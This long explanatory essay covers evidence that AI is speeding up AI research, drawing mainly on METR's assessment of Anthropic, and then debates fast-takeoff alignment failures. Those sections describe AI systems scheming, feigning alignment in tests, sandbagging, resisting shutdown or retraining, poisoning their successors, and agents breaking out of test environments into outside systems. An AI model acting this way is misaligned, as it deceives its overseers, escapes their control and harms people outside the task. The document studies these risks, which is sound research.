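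According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The all-developer figure of 1.3 would put AI's contribution at the top of that range, while the main estimate of 1.7 would put it far above.

It would also make the staff surveys look better. Under the rule of thumb above, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI requires researchers to be almost four times as productive, which is about what Anthropic's staff claimed in the spring and Redwood found so hard to believe. The rule is rough, and the models have improved since then, so the staff may still have been exaggerating at the time. But anyone who accepts METR's central estimate should be slower to dismiss them. (Cunningham and colleagues assumed a fourfold gain when they found the self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself, so vindicating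 the surveys would not by itself reverse that result.)

The average rate can rise without a lasting change of pace. Suppose an index normally gains one point a month, and one unusually good model adds eleven extra points at once. The index gains 23 points that year instead of 12, or 1.9 times as many, although the underlying pace has not changed. Mowshowitz allows that Anthropic's public models could fit this pattern, with a single jump at Mythos Preview. Later models that Anthropic used internally make it harder to treat the jump as a one-off, and adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

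METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, an analysis of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, which are close to the quantities that Cunningham and colleagues wanted companies to publish. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations.

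The assessment had other limits. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

This gives little reason to think that METR exaggerated. If anything, the company's public account was too cautious. Its August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

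The factor of two matters in practice. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

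Based on the assessment, Anthropic's models are likely improving faster than they used to, at least on tasks with clear success criteria, and AI is likely an important reason. The assessment doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. Training compute kept growing throughout the period, even if its growth didn't speed up, and people still did the most important parts of model training. METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, and researchers there described "signs of life" of AI taking over more of that work. Those are reasons to expect further acceleration, but one year of faster progress isn't enough to predict how long the acceleration will last.

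### A different result at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to increases in its computing power and investment.

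A month later, by contrast, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) in The News International.

The two statements could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI to keep its old pace. That help would be a major factor in its gains without speeding them up. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind. He gave no measurement, so the October finding deserves more weight.

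Comparing the two companies is harder because they use different indices, and because Google DeepMind measured itself while METR examined Anthropic from outside. Anthropic may really be further ahead in using AI for research, or its index may give more weight to the programming tasks on which its models have improved most. Todd's best guess in the spring was that AECI contains more agentic and coding tasks than Epoch AI's index. METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4 lies between the two companies' results, so it would be a mistake to treat Anthropic's doubling as the pace of the whole field.

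### Are people discovering more?

If AI is speeding up research generally, the speed-up should eventually show up in discoveries. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes of slope in public records of discoveries. They found a sharp acceleration in discoveries of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in optimisation, the work of making algorithms faster or more efficient.

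Disclosures of software vulnerabilities have risen sharply in 2026. Developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, the count rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 in 2026 by late June. Microsoft was disclosing flaws at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited grew by only 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all recorded vulnerabilities. This may be because exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, or because many of the newly found flaws matter less.

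In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers per month almost doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. More papers doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge, and lists of famous open problems are usually too short to show a trend. METR counted three problems on its five long-standing lists that people had solved with AI in 2026, and called this weak evidence.

Optimisation is the closest of the three to AI research, and it is where METR found the least evidence of acceleration. METR examined seven long-running records, including the speed of training a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the number of operations theoretically needed to multiply large matrices. Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. AI did set a record for training an image classifier, cutting the previous best time of 2.59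 seconds by about 23%, but people had made equally large improvements before.

METR found this puzzling, since researchers had reported AI beating the best known results on several optimisation problems at very little cost. Companies may be keeping their advances secret, since a better way to train models gives them an edge over competitors. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Claude Fable 5 model will help develop frontier language models, so outsiders may be working with weaker tools. Another possible explanation is that people have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that secrecy is part of the explanation, but because of the redactions, nobody outside the company can check whether its algorithms have improved unusually fast.

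### Longer tasks

METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, known as the time horizon, comes from fitting a curve to a system's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person would need, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the system succeeds half the time.

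*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and they are also improving on work that is hard to score.

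A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can replace someone for 27 hours. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%. Fitting the curve to those two points puts b at about 0.53 and the 90% horizon at only 13 minutes. The 90% figure is an extrapolation, but it shows why someone who needs reliable work gets much less from a model than its headline horizon suggests.

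The longest horizons are the hardest to measure. In METR (2026), the January version of the task set, only 31 of 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For the longest tasks, METR had often estimated how long people would take instead of timing them. The new tasks help, but they make comparisons with older figures less exact.

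A constant doubling time means steady exponential growth, however fast. The doubling time was about seven months before 2024 and has since fallen, which suggests that progress is accelerating. Epoch AI found a similar speed-up, concentrated in programming and mathematics, on three of the four capability measures it examined. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which learn well on tasks where a computer can check the result. People developed these models, so the speed-up since 2024 is not in itself evidence that AI is driving its own progress.

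### Forecasts

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than before. One of the main reasons was that the group expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. By August 2026, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI.

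METR's assessment then contradicted one of the main reasons for the delay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined METR's doubling with its guess of 80% to get a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the original scenario. Every author now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

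The update is a sensible response to surprising evidence, but it depends heavily on one number. If the all-developer estimate is more accurate, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3, and the lead over the scenario could disappear. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in their modelling, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. The forecast moved years later and then years earlier within twelve months, so its error bars should probably be wider than in either version.

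The date also depends on whether the pace keeps rising. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If the pace instead stayed at twice the old rate, the next two years would bring as much progress as four years did before. If it averaged four times the old rate next year and eight times the year after, those two years would bring twelve years' worth. METR's public evidence is consistent with both a pace that stays doubled and one that keeps rising.

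Forecasters' records offer some support for the shorter dates. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

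Those results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI will soon slow down. They are weaker evidence for an explosion, because the forecasts concerned measures such as benchmark scores and revenue, which can beat expectations without any self-sustaining loop. Such judgements can also change quickly. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March, after Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too low. METR's latest figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although the change of tasks makes the two only roughly comparable.

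Interviews with researchers are less useful for judging the speed of progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this result can't be generalized to all AI researchers. Only about one in seven of the 182 people invited took part, and those who worry about the subject were probably more likely to accept. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations, and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models.

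The disagreements within the group are more informative, because they are harder to explain by how its members were selected. Researchers at leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. The company researchers may have known more about what was coming, or they may have absorbed their employers' expectations. Field and colleagues also found that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the best coding and research systems for internal use. That prediction has held up fairly well. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, depends partly on models that the public could not use.

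## Which alignment failures depend on a fast takeoff?

Researchers connect four alignment failures specifically with a fast takeoff. Only one requires a sudden jump in ability, though a gradual version of it does not. Speed affects the others mainly by leaving people less time to notice and correct faults. All four are speculative because they rest on assumptions about future systems that nobody has yet confirmed by observation.

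### What each failure assumes

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term "treacherous turn" for what happens when an AI system behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. The system must have aims that conflict with its developers' aims, and it must understand that they would retrain it if they found out. Retraining would stop it from achieving its present aims, so MIRI expects a capable system to resist retraining as it would any other obstacle. A treacherous turn doesn't require rapid progress, since a system that can hide its aims could do so for years.

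Waiting is risky for a deceptive system, though, because developers replace their models every few months and the replacement may have different aims. In a slow takeoff, the system might therefore have to act early, when it is more likely to fail and get caught. MIRI also expects the first systems that try to deceive their testers to be bad at it, but worries that people will take their clumsiness as a sign that the behaviour is harmless.

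The second failure is the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that an AI's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but that its alignment will not carry over. He expects this to happen in a single leap that leaves one system able to threaten the whole world. He does not think it requires recursive self-improvement, since humans outstripped every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains.

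The third is the corruption of successor systems. Ord warns that one unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it, and Chan and colleagues describe misaligned systems "poisoning" the development of their successors. An AI that does a laboratory's research might select the next model's training data, grade its answers and write the software that monitors it. It could use any of these jobs to pass on a hidden aim. It would first have to work out how to give another system particular aims, which it might find as hard as people do, but it could also pass on a fault by accident.

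A corrupted AI system could pass its corruption on to its successors at any takeoff speed if nobody checks its work. Suppose a thorough check takes people three months. If each system takes three months to build the next, a corrupted system can produce only one successor before the check is finished. If building the next system takes a week, there could be thirteen successors by then.

The fourth is the claim that people will get only one critical try. If many alignment problems don't appear in weaker systems, as MIRI holds, developers will have to solve them the first time they matter. At any takeoff speed, some system will be the first that could do irreversible harm. The claim is alarming because of the further idea that experience with weaker systems won't help much.

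The first Moon landing also had to work on the first attempt. But Apollo 10 had already flown most of the mission and taken its lander to within about 16 kilometres of the surface, so little of Apollo 11's mission was untried. A slow, continuous takeoff would allow similar rehearsals. The comparison fails if an AI can tell a rehearsal from the real thing, because it could behave differently in each, whereas the Moon was the same for both missions. The claim that alignment must work on the first attempt also assumes that one failure would be fatal, which is less likely if several developers have systems of similar strength that don't share the same fault.

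| Failure | Needs a sudden jump in ability? | What becomes harder when progress is faster | Could it happen in a slow takeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn | No | Catching weaker systems that deceive badly | Yes, if the system can hide its aims |
| Sharp left turn, as Soares describes it | Yes | Retraining the system before it becomes dangerous | Only if one system leaps ahead partway through |
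| Gradual version, in which abilities slowly outgrow alignment | No | Keeping alignment training up to date | Yes |
| Corrupted successors | No | Checking each system before it builds the next | Yes |
| Only one critical try | No, but a jump makes earlier practice less useful | Practising on systems close to the dangerous one | Yes |

### Evolution and the sharp left turn

Soares bases his case partly on human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that spread their genes, and so produced drives such as hunger and a desire for sex. When their descendants became intelligent enough to understand genetics, they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Yet their abilities extended to building rockets, which evolution had never selected for.

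He also offers an explanation that would apply to AI. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same facts and logic hold everywhere. A system that has learned some of these lessons is therefore likely to learn the rest. But accurate thinking is useful for almost any aim, and nothing comparable leads a system to adopt the aims its developers prefer.

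Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters in video games switch it off and to answer moral questions. Both efforts appear to work. The AI then becomes capable enough to see that being switched off would prevent it from finishing what it is doing. It keeps its general reasoning skill but stops accepting shutdown.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the comparison with evolution is a bad one. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that human abilities took off because culture let humans pass on some of what they learned. Without culture, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only slight genetic changes reach the next generation.

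Pope estimates the size of the effect. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters their culture, culture still advances more than 100,000 times as fast as the genes do:

1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

AI developers don't throw away learning on this scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of splitting it among millions of much smaller ones. So an AI would have no comparable amount of wasted effort to recover. Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could still happen if AI did AI research or gathered its own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than the one humans got from culture, and more opportunity to experiment along the way.

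He also rejects the lesson Soares draws from condoms. Soares treats modern people as a system that evolution trained in one environment and that now misbehaves in another. But each person learns afresh, so people today are the product of a new training run in new surroundings. Their brains' reward systems never referred to spreading genes, whereas developers can train an AI directly on the behaviour they want.

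Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that Pope goes too far in ruling out any use of evolution as evidence. He argues that being able to explain one event doesn't make it irrelevant to others, and that the same standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent. One rejoinder in the same discussion is that the causes at work in evolution and in AI development differ too much for evolution to tell us about AI development.

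Pope has the stronger argument about speed. Soares relies on evolution as evidence that a sudden jump is likely, but Pope gives a specific reason for the human jump that mostly doesn't apply to AI. Reasoning models have made the contrast between evolution and AI training a little less clear, since they can work through very long chains of thought before training adjusts them. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* raised this point. Another replied that developers can train on the contents of that reasoning, while evolution could never act directly on what an animal had learned, and that a language model starts with some knowledge of human values.

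Pope's objection is weaker against Soares's explanation of why abilities might outgrow alignment, because that explanation is about the kind of feedback a system gets and doesn't depend on the evolution of human intelligence.

### Which generalises further?

Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he replaces it with a story about Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted them to spread their genes, so she gave them sensible drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain. She tested the design in Africa, where it worked well, and then left. When she returns today, she finds people taking drugs to suppress their hunger and exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen.

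Ev chose the drives herself and tested the result, so she didn't make the mistake Pope attributes to evolution. The trouble came because people kept thinking of new ideas, picking out the good ones and building on them, which changed their circumstances and gave them choices that no test had covered. Byrnes thinks Pope concentrates on how people pass ideas on and neglects how they judge them. An AI that could think of ideas, judge them and build on them by itself would also create new situations, and its developers might be as surprised as Ev was.

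Byrnes doesn't think the change has to be very sharp. He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years. That is the gradual version in the table, and it is easier to defend than Soares's single leap.

The opposing view, which Byrnes takes partly from the researcher Beren Millidge, is that alignment should generalise further than ability. People usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a devastating plague can still firmly oppose making one. If an AI learns such preferences, they should still guide it in areas where it knows more than its teachers, and it can ask when it is unsure.

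Whether this is enough depends a good deal on supervision. Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch much more closely. If people take part in each new discovery, they can explain what they want in light of it. Chan and colleagues worry that automating AI research will deprive people of the opportunity and expertise to do this. A fast takeoff would make the problem worse, even if the AI's abilities never jumped, because people couldn't keep up with what it was learning.

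Pope suggests testing part of the dispute by applying a recent advance in AI ability to a model and measuring whether an alignment method becomes less effective. He lists eight methods and eleven advances, which would give 88 pairs to try. He expects the methods to keep working after each advance with some ordinary engineering, except for those that depend on a model's internal structure. He is also more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, since small effects could build up over many rounds and move the AIs away from human values.

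Success in most of these tests would not reassure Soares much. He said in advance that he wouldn't count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against him, because he expects weak systems to do well on such measures. He did say that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't say exactly which levels. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly criticizes Soares's later work with Yudkowsky as closer to an extended metaphor than a testable theory.

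Mathematics is also a weak test of whether alignment holds when AI goes well beyond its training. AI has recently done this in mathematics without any known collapse in its alignment. But a computer can check a proof, so an AI doing mathematics doesn't need the broader judgement that Byrnes is concerned with. A new theorem also gives it few new ways to act on the world.

### Counting the schemers

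A treacherous turn requires a system with hidden aims, and researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce one. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such a system a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He estimated about a 25% chance that a model would be a schemer if it was somewhat better than humans, pursued goals coherently, understood its own situation, and was trained on long, varied real-world tasks with methods similar to those used in 2023.

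Much of the case rests on a counting argument. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would help it survive to pursue that goal afterwards, whereas a system that does well because it has the intended goal must have a fairly specific one. There are therefore many more possible schemers, so training might be expected to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version, in which the number of possible schemers is a reason to take scheming seriously unless something about training rules it out.

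Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to get those 992 right and answer the rest arbitrarily has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those ways give wrong answers to new problems, but the network still learned to add.

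Bad solutions exist, and they can lie close to good ones. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately trained networks to get their training examples right but do no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to many of these networks but ended at a network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Training doesn't choose among the possible networks at random, so counting them is little help in predicting which one it will produce.

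In the discussion that followed, Byrnes and others replied that the comparison should count the possible settings of the network, not the possible lists of answers. A simple rule such as addition takes up only a small part of a network's capacity, and the rest can be set in many ways without affecting the answers. A large table of memorised answers leaves much less room, so fewer settings produce it. Counting settings therefore favours the simple rule, which matches what happens in practice. Byrnes argues that simplicity gives little reassurance about an AI's goals, because the simplest possible goal would almost certainly not be the one developers intended.

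A small experiment mentioned in the same discussion suggests that training can sometimes pick out the right goal. An AI trained to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end, learned to run to the right instead. When researchers moved the coin in just a few per cent of the training levels, the AI learned to go for the coin. Byrnes answers that this AI was far too simple to scheme. An AI that understood its training could behave correctly wherever the coin was, whatever its real goal.

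Carlsmith defended the vaguer argument with the example of Bob, who ate out in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other evidence, it would be strange to be confident that Bob didn't eat Chinese food. Learning that he had recently played golf in a town with more cinemas than golf courses wouldn't do much to justify that confidence. But Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about Bob's tastes, or about what training tends to produce, should quickly outweigh the count.

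The count can also depend on how someone describes the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the example of drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle is one-third if you choose its two endpoints at random, one-half if you choose its distance from the centre, and one-quarter if you choose its midpoint. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how to choose the line. The post concludes that counting arguments justify uncertainty about an AI's goals but can't support a confident prediction.

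That conclusion also applies to Belrose and Pope, who put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify an estimate that low. They offer separate evidence, such as signs that networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which would be poorly suited to long chains of if-then reasoning. But models now write out long chains of reasoning before they act, so this is less reassuring than it was in 2024. Counting arguments can't resolve the very large gap between 0.1% and 25%.

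None of these arguments depends on takeoff speed. They concern what training produces once a system can understand its situation and plan ahead, whether developers took months or decades to get there.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models could deliberately underperform on tests when told to. It had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's summary of the report, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

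A year later, AISI was more worried about whether tests would reveal such behaviour at all. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved. In 96% of cases in one of its tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

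The 96% figure makes good test results less informative. A scheming model might, for example, misbehave in 5% of the situations it thinks are real and never when it suspects a test. If 100 scenarios all seemed real to it, testers would have a better than 99% chance of catching it at least once. If it suspected a test in 96 of them, the chance would fall to about 19%. But the figure doesn't show that the model that was tested was hiding anything. That model might behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, and the tests may simply have looked artificial.

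Agents have also misbehaved when nobody was looking for misbehaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cyber security test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. AISI describes a model that was given a test made unsolvable by a set-up mistake and tried to get into the testing system from an outside service. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI also paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people outside the task.

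These cases are good evidence that capable agents can exceed their instructions and get past barriers, but weaker evidence of scheming. *Scheming AIs* points out that a model concerned only with its reward for the current task might also fake good behaviour or try to escape, and the incidents fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a long-term plan to gain power. Either kind of model could do serious damage, but one that takes every opportunity is easier to catch than one that waits until it is likely to succeed.

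Research on how alignment training carries over to new situations has given mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test made of fictional dilemmas, a very different task from giving advice. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on the test but not in separate audits.

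In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Alignment can generalise a long way with the right training, but developers can't yet rely on it to do so. The failed attempt in *Teaching Claude Why* is a practical worry because a laboratory that looked only at the test would have thought it had solved the problem. Lindsey's observation fits the gradual version of Soares's prediction fairly well, but it doesn't support the sharp version, in which abilities improve suddenly and alignment doesn't keep up.

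### From current models to far more capable ones

Bad behaviour in a current model tells researchers more about future systems than good behaviour does. If an agent breaks out of its test environment today, nobody can say that its training methods reliably prevent this, and developers need a reason to think that greater ability would solve the problem. Good behaviour could mean that the model is aligned, that it can't yet do harm, or that it noticed the test. The last explanation becomes harder to rule out as models get better at recognising tests.

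Experiments on current models are still useful. They can show which kinds of training generalise, as *Teaching Claude Why* did, and whether the results hold from one generation to the next. A method that kept working through several large increases in ability would deserve more trust, though the next increase might still break it, especially if it were sudden.

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to have the fault they are worried about. MIRI cites Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model trained with secret instructions kept them hidden during testing and made some rather inept calculations about when to lie. Since Anthropic had put the instructions there, this doesn't show that scheming arises by itself. But if one team hides an aim in a model and another team tries to find it, the second team's success rate shows how much to trust a search that finds nothing,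 at least for aims of that kind.

Repeating the exercise with each new model would show whether detection was keeping up. If auditors found nearly all the planted aims in one generation but only half in the next, developers would have good reason to stop relying on audits that found nothing, even if the models were improving slowly.

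## Should a possible fast takeoff set alignment priorities?

The possibility of a fast takeoff does not by itself determine which alignment work should come first. Preparing for one uses people and money that could go elsewhere, so the choice depends on how much good each option would do in the circumstances where it helps, and how likely those circumstances are. The possibility is a strong reason to begin some work now, but a much weaker reason to specialise in failures that only a fast takeoff could cause, because a lot of other work would help at any speed.

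### Why work on fast takeoff first?

Losing control of an intelligence explosion could, at worst, cause human extinction, and Chan and colleagues warn that it may be too late to act once an explosion begins. Laws, institutions and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

High stakes alone don't justify prioritizing fast takeoff, since a slow takeoff could also end in disaster. There must also be some reason to think the same work would achieve more if takeoff is fast than if it is slow. One common reason is that few other people would have had time to help.

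*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early, and on risks that might come early. This is because nobody knows when a risk will arrive, each extra researcher adds less than the last, and more people will probably join later. The paper concludes that we may be underinvesting in the possibility that AI comes soon, even if this is relatively unlikely, because there would be no time to make up for it afterwards.

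An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives when only 100 people have worked on the problem, and an 80% chance that it arrives when 1,000 have. Suppose too that every doubling of the workforce brings the same gain, so that one more person adds an amount proportional to 1 divided by the number already there. The value of one more person is then:

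early arrival: 0.2 ÷ 100 = 0.002

late arrival: 0.8 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0008

Preparing for AI to arrive early is worth two and a half times as much as preparing for it to arrive later, although early arrival is only a quarter as likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

Another reason is the influence that people working on AI safety have now. According to the research note *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, many of them work at the leading companies or collaborate with them. They would probably have less influence if a government took over the main project, or if the lead passed to China.

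These arguments, though, are about how soon AI will arrive, not how fast takeoff will be. Early arrival and fast takeoff probably go together to some extent, since, according to the note, takeoff is likely to be slower if AI arrives later. But Christiano's smooth takeoff could start early, while Byrnes thinks the new paradigm that would lead to his sudden takeoff could be 25 years away. Today's shortage of researchers is no special reason to prepare for Byrnes's takeoff, because many more could join the field before it happened.

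### Work that can't wait

Some research takes a long time no matter how many people work on it. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. If an alignment method needs ten successive three-month rounds of theory and testing, it will take two and a half years even with unlimited staff. Waiting for AI to supply the staff would not help unless AI also shortened each round.

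Ord was less sure of this effect than of the others he discussed. The business examples he knew suggested that a head start of a couple of years was usually enough, whereas he expected to have decades.

Ord's main reason for waiting was that people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, only to find that another risk mattered more or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Researchers who start later know more about the problem. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later. Recruiting people or choosing a better direction could be worth ten times as much. An early hour of recruitment, for instance, might produce a hundred hours of work later.

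But Ord was relying on a survey in which experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or 2050 for some of the leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, plenty of time for new recruits to contribute. If such AI arrives in two years, a new recruit may barely have finished training. Researchers can also now study systems that do real AI research, so they can see the problem much more clearly than in 2014. The reasoning that favoured building up a field in 2014 now favours more direct work, at least for anyone who expects such AI soon.

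In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over if it were misaligned. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks governments and universities should do much more to hedge against an early arrival, but he worries that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started to bet on it.

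Ord had put off writing another book because he thought it would come too late. But a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gave a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive within that time, which lowered the book's expected value by only about 20%. He guesses that when someone's best project would take five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI's possible arrival.

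That calculation depends heavily on Ord's one-in-five figure, which he gave before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Someone who now puts the chance within five years at 60% should expect a five-year project to keep only 40% of its value. Ord has since agreed in an interview with Wiblin that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but he still wants a balanced mix.

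### A worked example

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff. Project A helps only if takeoff is fast, and project B helps only if it isn't. A is the better choice if:

p × (value of A in a fast takeoff) > (1 − p) × (value of B otherwise)

So A has to be at least (1 − p)/p times as valuable in its case as B is in the other. The second column of the table shows the required ratio when both projects are equally likely to succeed. The third column shows it when A is only one-third as likely to succeed as B, perhaps because A's researchers have no dangerous systems to test their ideas on.

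The last column compares A with a third project, C, which does half as much good as A in a fast takeoff and 80% as much as B otherwise. All three projects are equally likely to succeed. The figures are still ratios of A's value to B's.

| Probability of fast takeoff | A against B | A against B, if A is a third as likely to succeed | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 30.4 |
| 20% | 4 | 12 | 6.4 |
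| 50% | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |

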